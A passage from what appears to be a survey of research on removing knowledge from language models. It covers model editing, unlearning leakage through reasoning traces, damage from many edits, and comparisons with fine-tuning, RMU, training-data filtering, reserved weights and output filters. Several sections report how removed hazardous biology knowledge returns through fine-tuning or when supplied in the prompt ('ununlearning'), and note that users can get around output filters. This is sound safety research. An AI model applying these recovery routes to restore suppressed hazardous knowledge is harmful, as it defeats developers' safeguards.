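| 2 | 95 | 60 | 99 | 88 |
| 3 | 92 | 33 | 97 | 47 |
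| 4 | 89 | 27 | 95 | 34 |

Length made little difference to the ordinary models. When MEMIT searches for the new value, it scores each token of the answer given the correct tokens before it, and an ordinary model writes in the same order.

In a diffusion model, the adapted search only considered a completely blank answer. To make Lionel Messi's team "Inter Miami", for example, it scored both words with both positions blank. Once the model fills in "Inter", its hidden states change, including those for Messi's name, because attention in these models works in both directions. For 33% to 53% of the LLaDA edits that predicted every token correctly from the blank state, revealing one correct token made at least one of the remaining predictions wrong.

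To correct this, they revealed randomly chosen parts of the answer during the search. Success on four-token answers rose from 27% to 73% in LLaDA and from 34% to 80% in Dream. The same correction raised AlphaEdit's success in LLaDA from 34% to 91%. The problem therefore comes mainly from a mismatch between how the editor finds the edit and how the model writes. An unfinished new answer doesn't mean that the old one has returned, because the test only measures whether the model produces the new one.

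### Leakage in reasoning traces

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before their final answer. The trace can contain information that the answer leaves out, so *REDaCT* (2026) defines the goal of unlearning in these models as removing the targeted information from both.

In *R-TOFU*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) added realistic reasoning traces to TOFU's questions about fictitious authors and trained a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on them. Fine-tuning methods that targeted only the final answer left much of the information in the traces. Some answers that had seemed forgotten also reappeared when the researchers made the models skip or shorten their reasoning.

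Leakage also occurs with real knowledge. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) tested a model on WMDP's hazardous-knowledge questions after unlearning. Another language model, used as a judge, classified 19.7% of the traces as still revealing sensitive information. That category includes traces that only add relevant background, so the share that gave away an answer may be smaller.

*ShadowBench* (2026) tracked a model as it was trained to forget Elon Musk. After one pass through the training data, its answers shared little wording with the original ones, but almost all of its reasoning traces still named him until the training had badly damaged the model. To test whether the names mattered, the researchers took 50 questions that a model had answered correctly and told it not to mention the subject's name while reasoning. Accuracy fell from 100% to 63%. This suggests that the model uses the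 name to work out its answer, although any disruptive instruction could have lowered a score that started at 100%.

A reasoning trace that leaks more than the final answer is easy to misread. In *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) made a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model memorise a distinctive phrase about each of 60 invented authors. They then trained it to forget the phrases, but applied the forgetting loss only to the final answers. Given the first six tokens of a phrase, the model completed the phrase in 60% of its answers and 83% of its traces.

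The 23-point gap doesn't measure how much the weights retain, because it depends heavily on what the trace contains. When the researchers replaced the trace with a short neutral sentence, without changing the weights, the model completed only 37% of the phrases in its answers. After a second training run with a different random seed, the same replacement raised the figure to 100%. In another model, the gap was −92 points because the software couldn't find the end of the trace and counted the leaked text as part of the answer.

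The completed phrases are still evidence that some of the removed information remains in the model. The prompt contains only the first six tokens, so the rest must come from the weights unless it can be guessed.

All these models learned to forget through training rather than computed edits. An edited model may have the same weakness, because its trace is also part of the text that precedes its answer, and the trace is likely to contain words related to the old answer. Only a direct test could show how often this happens.

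### Damage from many edits

Each edit can disturb more than its target, and the damage accumulates. *Model Editing at Scale* used ROME to edit GPT-J one fact at a time and found that the damage came in two phases. At first, the model gradually forgot earlier edits and got worse at ordinary language tasks. Then, after between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit made it almost unusable. These disabling edits moved the edited layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did.

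Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* that most methods preserved Llama 2 7B's general abilities for only about 20 edits, though PMET still preserved them after hundreds. After 10,000 successive edits, the models they tested answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters. Such a model discloses nothing only because it can no longer answer. Models trained to follow instructions deteriorated more slowly, as did larger models edited with ROME.

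Yang and colleagues also tested successive edits by letting the model write its own answers. After 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, only 0.1% of the ROME edits still worked, and none of the MEMIT edits did. They used a repaired version of ROME, so a known inconsistency in the original code doesn't explain the result.

One possible cause is that an edit distorts how the model represents other things. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on 2,048 invented entities arranged in rings, so that each entity had fixed neighbours. The model's hidden states formed rings too. Editing one fact with ROME could distort the whole ring, especially when the edit moved an entity further from its original place. The model then made more mistakes about other entities. They saw similar distortions in how pretrained Llama and Mamba models represent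 the days of the week, but they present this explanation as a hypothesis.

Making edits together avoids much of the damage. In tests by Yang and colleagues, MEMIT worked best when it made all its edits in one batch. The next table shows how Llama 3 8B performed after the 1,000 edits by Park and colleagues. General ability is the average score on five tests, including general knowledge, common sense and programming. Repetition counts repeated words and short phrases in the model's text, so lower is better.

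| Method | General ability | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 | 11.1 |
| PMET | 48.5 | 16.5 |
| CoRE | 47.6 | 13.3 |
| MEMIT | 47.1 | 13.1 |
| JEEP | 45.9 | 21.8 |
| FT-M | 16.6 | 128.9 |
| EMMET | 7.4 | 29.3 |

MEMIT, PMET and CoRE preserved most of the model's abilities. The losses were larger in Mistral 7B, where general ability fell from 51.4 to 45.8 with MEMIT and 45.3 with CoRE. Broken replies can also go unnoticed in average scores. After MEMIT's edits, one model completed "Louis Bonaparte spoke the language" by repeating "Dutch language" until it reached the length limit. Such a reply can pass even the strict test, because that test only checks which answers appear.

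AlphaEdit's projection is another way to limit damage. But the detailed results on free writing and lost abilities come from models with 12 billion parameters or fewer, so they don't show how many edits a current frontier model could take before its writing or abilities got worse.

### When free answers reveal less

In the tests of PISCES and ROCR described earlier, the edits suppressed answers to open questions much more than answers to multiple-choice ones, so free writing isn't always the test an edit is most likely to fail.

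Multiple choice is easier for the model because the right answer is already in the prompt, and the model only has to rank it above three others. To answer an open question, the model has to make the right name more probable than every other continuation, and a modest disturbance can prevent that.

Low scores on open questions may also reflect general damage to the model, as some of CRISP's did, so researchers need to also check the model's open answers about similar topics.

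Which result matters more depends on what an attacker already knows. An attacker with no idea where a person works needs the model to produce the employer's name, but one with a short list of employers can ask a multiple-choice question. An edited model that doesn't reveal the employer when asked an open question could still pick the right one from the list.

### Putting the information back through the prompt

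A model that holds no trace of the removed information can still use it if a user supplies it. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) call this "ununlearning" in *UnUnlearning*. It relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to apply definitions and examples from its prompt without changing its weights.

They illustrate it with a model that has forgotten what a tiger is. The model still knows what cats are, and what "big" and "striped" mean. A user can therefore define a tiger as a big, striped cat and ask questions about it. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove the building blocks too, but the model needs "big" and "striped" to reason about zebras. If M is the original model, M̂ the unlearned one and X the forgotten material, the claim is

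M̂(explanation + X) ≈ M(X)

The unlearned model behaves like the original once the prompt contains a suitable explanation of what was removed. This applies even to a model retrained without any text about tigers, so no removal method can prevent it. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers who want to prevent harmful uses also need to filter prompts and outputs.

Shumailov and colleagues give an argument, not an experiment, and how strong it is depends on what the developer wants to remove. A capable model may be able to work out a dangerous procedure from general chemistry and a few hints, but it can't work out a stranger's phone number that way, because nothing else it knows implies the number. A user who puts the number in the prompt already has it. They therefore leave privacy out of their argument.

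Ununlearning also differs from the failures above in the source of the information. If an edited model names Tim Cook's old employer after a sentence about the iPhone, the link between the two probably survived in the weights. But a model that answers questions about tigers from a definition in its prompt may have nothing about tigers in its weights. In that case, the removal was complete but didn't prevent the behaviour.

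## How does editing compare with fine-tuning and with filtering the training data?

After a model is trained, a developer who wants it to stop expressing certain material can edit its weights, fine-tune it or screen its replies. Before training, the developer can also leave the material out of the training data or make the model store it in weights that are easy to delete.

### Three ways to fine-tune a model to forget

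Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, each step pushes that token's score down with a strength proportional to 1 − p, so the push is about ten times as strong at p = 1% as at p = 90%. Gradient ascent therefore speeds up as it succeeds, instead of slowing down as ordinary training does, which helps explain why it ruins models so easily. It also doesn't retrace the path of the original training. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* concludes that it leaves the underlying hidden states largely intact.

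RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, targets hidden states instead of answers. The developer chooses one layer, a random direction u and a strength c, and trains the model to minimise

average of ‖h(forget text) − c × u‖² + α × average of ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

Here h is the hidden state at that layer and h₀ is the original model's. The first term replaces the hidden state on hazardous text with a meaningless one, and the second keeps hidden states on other text unchanged. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced the method. An early version, called CUT, changed only three layers and pushed hidden states away from those of an expert and towards those of a novice. It lowered Zephyr 7B's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and its MMLU score only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Selective Synaptic Dampening,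 which had worked well on some image classifiers, lowered accuracy on the same questions only to 55.2% and reduced the MMLU score to 41.5%. Linear probes on the CUT models did little better than guessing, which the researchers took as a sign that CUT did more than superficially mask the knowledge. Relearning tests have since shown that RMU leaves most of the knowledge recoverable.

*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises methods like RMU for disturbing hidden states without regard to the features in them. CRISP is more selective. It runs a sparse autoencoder on text about the unwanted concept and on ordinary text, and picks the features that are much more active on the text about the concept. It then trains small additional matrices to suppress those features, with extra loss terms to preserve fluency and the hidden states on ordinary text.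 The developer can merge these matrices into the weights, and the model then works without the autoencoder.

### Teaching a model to refuse by editing it

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing as Unlearning*, tested whether editing methods can compete with fine-tuning when the new answer is a refusal such as "I don't know". They compared five editing methods with DPO, gradient ascent and two variants of gradient ascent. One variant, gradient difference, also trains on retained data. The other, KL minimisation, keeps predictions on that data close to the original model's.

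In one test, the researchers tried to make the models forget the answers to 40 of TOFU's questions about the real world, which the models had learned in their original training. The other test used PISTOL, a set of invented sales and employment contracts. The researchers first fine-tuned the models until they knew all of them, then tried to make the models forget the answers to 20 questions about the contracts. The table gives the percentage of words in the correct answer that also appear in the model's reply, first for the questions to forget, where lower is better, and then for the questions to keep, where higher is better.

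| Method | Llama 2 7B, world facts | Mistral 7B, world facts | Llama 2 7B, contracts | Mistral 7B, contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 16 / 69 | 27 / 76 |
| Gradient difference | 30 / 62 | 0 / 52 | 25 / 80 | 22 / 76 |
| KL minimisation | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 82 / 98 | 8 / 34 |
| DPO | 36 / 45 | 3 / 43 | 18 / 86 | 0 / 6 |
| ROME | 1 / 4 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 2 |
| MEMIT | 2 / 1 | – | 0 / 0 | – |
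| GRACE | 65 / 82 | 93 / 82 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| WISE | 28 / 76 | 5 / 13 | 68 / 94 | 5 / 36 |
| AlphaEdit | 8 / 69 | 26 / 66 | 5 / 25 | 5 / 12 |

Li and colleagues conclude that editing works well for removing knowledge learned in the original training. On Llama, the gap between the two numbers is 61 points for AlphaEdit and 32 for gradient difference, the best of the fine-tuning methods. On Mistral, gradient difference does better, with a gap of 52 points compared with 40 for AlphaEdit, so the advantage depends on the model.

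Fine-tuning did better than editing on the contracts with both models. The largest gap for any editor was 26 points on Llama and 31 on Mistral, compared with 68 and 54 for fine-tuning. AlphaEdit removed the chosen answers but also removed most of the others. The researchers suggest that models store fine-tuned knowledge differently from pretrained knowledge. The contracts are also very similar, so their keys probably overlap, and AlphaEdit protects only keys that resemble its sample of general text. Gradient difference and KL minimisation benefit from training on retained questions, but this can't fully explain the result, because gradient ascent doesn't use those questions and still did better than any editor.

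ROME and MEMIT failed because there were too many edits. Since all the questions can share one refusal, the researchers joined several questions into a single prompt and edited that. When they merged 80 world facts into 16 edits, the gaps on Llama rose to 62 points for ROME and 63 for MEMIT, about the same as AlphaEdit's 64 and slightly above gradient difference's 60.

Rewording the questions weakened every method that had left Llama usable. Llama's score on the world facts it was supposed to forget rose from 8 to 14 with AlphaEdit, from 30 to 42 with gradient difference, and from 28 to 46 with WISE.

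Word overlap can't distinguish a refusal from nonsense. When asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, one edited model replied "204 years ago", while the model treated with gradient difference revealed the answer by describing Jane Austen's birth. When the researchers had the model write a refusal tailored to each question before editing, twenty human raters found that the replies addressed the question better. Ratings of trustworthiness rose for AlphaEdit and fell slightly for WISE, which was still rated highest. These measures all assess output, and GRACE and WISE leave the original weights in place, so a good score for either means the information was suppressed rather than removed.

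### Comparing edits with a retrained model

Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, used a stricter standard. They edited a Llama 2 7B model trained on all of TOFU's fictitious authors, and compared it with one trained without the 10% of authors to be forgotten. They tried ROME, WISE and the prompt-based IKE with three kinds of replacement answer: the word "dummy", a false answer, and an evasive answer written by GPT-4.

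The comparison uses the truth ratio, which measures how a model rates correct answers against incorrect ones. On the forget set, a higher ratio means a weaker preference for the correct answer. Forget quality is the p-value from a test of whether the edited and retrained models have different distributions of this ratio. A p-value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference. Model utility combines nine scores on the retained authors, real authors and world facts.

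| Method and new answer | Truth ratio, forget set | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.67 | 1 | 0.61 |
| ROME, "dummy" | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| IKE, "dummy" | 0.51 | below 0.001 | 0.34 |
| IKE, false answer | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| IKE, evasive answer | 0.54 | below 0.001 | 0.45 |
| WISE, "dummy" | 0.52 | below 0.001 | 0.61 |
| WISE, false answer | 0.61 | below 0.001 | 0.60 |
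| WISE, evasive answer | 0.51 | below 0.001 | 0.61 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.85 | below 0.001 | 0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.82 | below 0.001 | 0.59 |
| KL minimisation | 0.87 | below 0.001 | 0 |
| Training to refuse | 0.55 | below 0.001 | 0.54 |

Only two settings pass, and neither convincingly removes the information. The model edited with ROME answers questions about the forgotten authors by repeating "dummy", and it has lost three quarters of its utility. IKE changes only the prompt, so it suppresses the information but leaves it in the model.

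The other settings fail to match the retrained model for different reasons. IKE with "dummy" gave the new answer on every edited prompt, yet its forget quality was close to zero. Making "dummy" likely doesn't change how likely the real answers are relative to one another, and the correct ones were still more likely. WISE keeps its edits in a separate memory that the software doesn't use when the model generates text, so the model went on giving the old answers. This also inflates its utility score, which is partly based on generated text. Gradient ascent and gradient difference go too far. The retrained model rates some answers as more likely than others even though it was never trained on the authors, and these two methods shrink that difference below the retrained model's level.

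When the new answers were false or evasive, the model edited with ROME wrote gibberish and produced no usable scores. It gave the new answer in 98.5% of cases when that answer was "dummy", but in only 4.6% with false answers and 9.0% with evasive ones. Hundreds of different sentences are harder to write into one matrix than a single repeated word. The fine-tuned models came from TOFU's developers and were taken from one fixed point in training, so other settings might have brought them closer to the reference.

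### Filtering the data before training

A model can't leak a fact that it never learned and can't infer. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how well this works by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text about dangerous biology. Their filter has two stages:

1. A language model extracts technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A simple search then flags every training document that contains at least two of these terms.
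2. A small classifier reads only the flagged documents and decides which ones to remove.

The classifier checks only the documents that the search flags, which are fewer than a tenth of the total, so it needs only about 0.83% as much computation as training the model. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document the search flags, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training.

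Filtering did not visibly lower scores on tests of unrelated knowledge. The researchers measured biology knowledge with WMDP-Bio, but found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of its questions right. So they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a test in which the model never sees the options side by side. On the added test, the filtered models did no better than chance.

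The methods differed most when the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biology text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, resembles RMU in that it trains the model to shift its hidden states away from their original directions when it processes hazardous text. Circuit breaking matched filtering at first, but it quickly failed even under fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which had no effect on the filtered models.

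O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 training steps isn't much for an attacker who can already run a hundred. They expect suitable training text to be harder to obtain than the computing power, since WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

Their experiments also support the argument for "ununlearning". When the prompt included the abstract of a paper containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, and adding it to a filtered model gave the broadest protection. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

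The researchers also tried to strengthen filtering by adding false documents about biology, much as model editing overwrites a fact. This gave no clear benefit and often raised the models' test scores, perhaps because the documents made them better at guessing. Filtering seems to suit precise knowledge better than general tendencies. Other groups that filtered out toxic text found their models were sometimes easier to manipulate.

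### Giving the knowledge its own weights

A filter can't stop a model from learning from documents that it misses. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, deal with this by keeping the unwanted text in training but controlling which weights learn from it. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), reserves a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer and treats three kinds of text differently:

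- On text labelled as unwanted, the whole model makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights change.
- On text labelled as safe, the reserved weights are set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- On all other text, training proceeds normally.

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. This step is as simple as deleting neurons in a finished model, but the developer already knows what the reserved weights hold.

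The method still works when some documents are missed, because the reserved weights soon become better than the rest of the model at processing the unwanted subject, so unlabelled text on that subject also mostly changes those weights. To measure leakage into the rest of the model, the researchers trained small models on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label. After the reserved weights were deleted, the model performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% as many. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

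In a more realistic test, they removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. SGTM suppressed biology more than a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science, and preserved more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything.

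| Method | Steps to recover biology | Biology tokens seen |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filter, biology only | 325 | 85 million |
| Filter, biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The filtered models had to learn most of the biology from scratch, so their figures show roughly how long that takes. RMU's model needed a seventh of the time, which suggests it still had most of the knowledge. SGTM's small advantage over the weaker filter may partly reflect a slightly worse model. When Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a filtered model of equal general performance, both recovered at about the same rate in the later steps.

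SGTM needs 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance, but a single training run produces two models, one with the knowledge, for trusted users, and one without it. The experiments used very small models and measured only how well they predict text, so the method's value for large models is still unproven.

### Screening what the model writes

A developer who runs a model on its own servers can also have a second model check each reply and block any that contains unwanted material. This leaves the weights unchanged and works on information from the user's prompt as well as on what the model has learned. Determined users can still get around such filters, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without them.

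### The options side by side

Few experiments cover more than two of these approaches. Studies of editing and of filtering have used different models and targeted different knowledge, and none of those described above compares how much computation the two require. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) says RMU requires a lot of computation because RMU calculates gradients over both the forget and retain data, but this is still far less than training a model from scratch requires. An asterisk in the table marks a cell for which no study discussed here compared editing directly with the alternatives.

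| Option | Cost | How much it can remove | Effect on other knowledge | Resistance to relearning | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact edits (MEMIT, AlphaEdit) | No training run* | Listed facts, up to thousands together | Often harms closely related facts | Very low; concepts returned completely in Llama 3.1 | The facts and a sample of general text |
| Feature and embedding edits (PISCES, EMBER) | A trained autoencoder or a factorisation* | Whole concepts | Varies with how clearly the features separate | Better than RMU, but much can return | A few hundred sentences, or an existing autoencoder |
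| Gradient ascent with a retaining term | Short training run* | All the examples supplied | Moderate harm, varying with the model | Low; recovery rate of at least 88% for pretrained facts* | Examples to forget and retain |
| RMU | Short training run on a few layers* | Whole topics | Less harm to similar topics than MEMIT | Low | Texts to forget and retain |
| CRISP | Short training run and a trained autoencoder* | Whole concepts | Halved open answers on similar topics in Gemma | Low alone, better with EMBER | Texts to forget and retain |
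| Filtering the training data | Under 1% of training if done beforehand, otherwise full retraining* | Whole topics* | None seen on unrelated tests; broad filters harm related subjects* | High; withstood 10,000 steps* | The full training data |
| Reserved weights (SGTM) | 5% to 6% more training computation* | Whole topics* | Small general loss* | Similar to filtering in small models* | The full training data, partly labelled |
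| Output filter | A check on every reply* | Any topic the filter can recognise* | None in the weights, but can block harmless replies* | None, because the knowledge is still there | Examples for the filter, not the original data |
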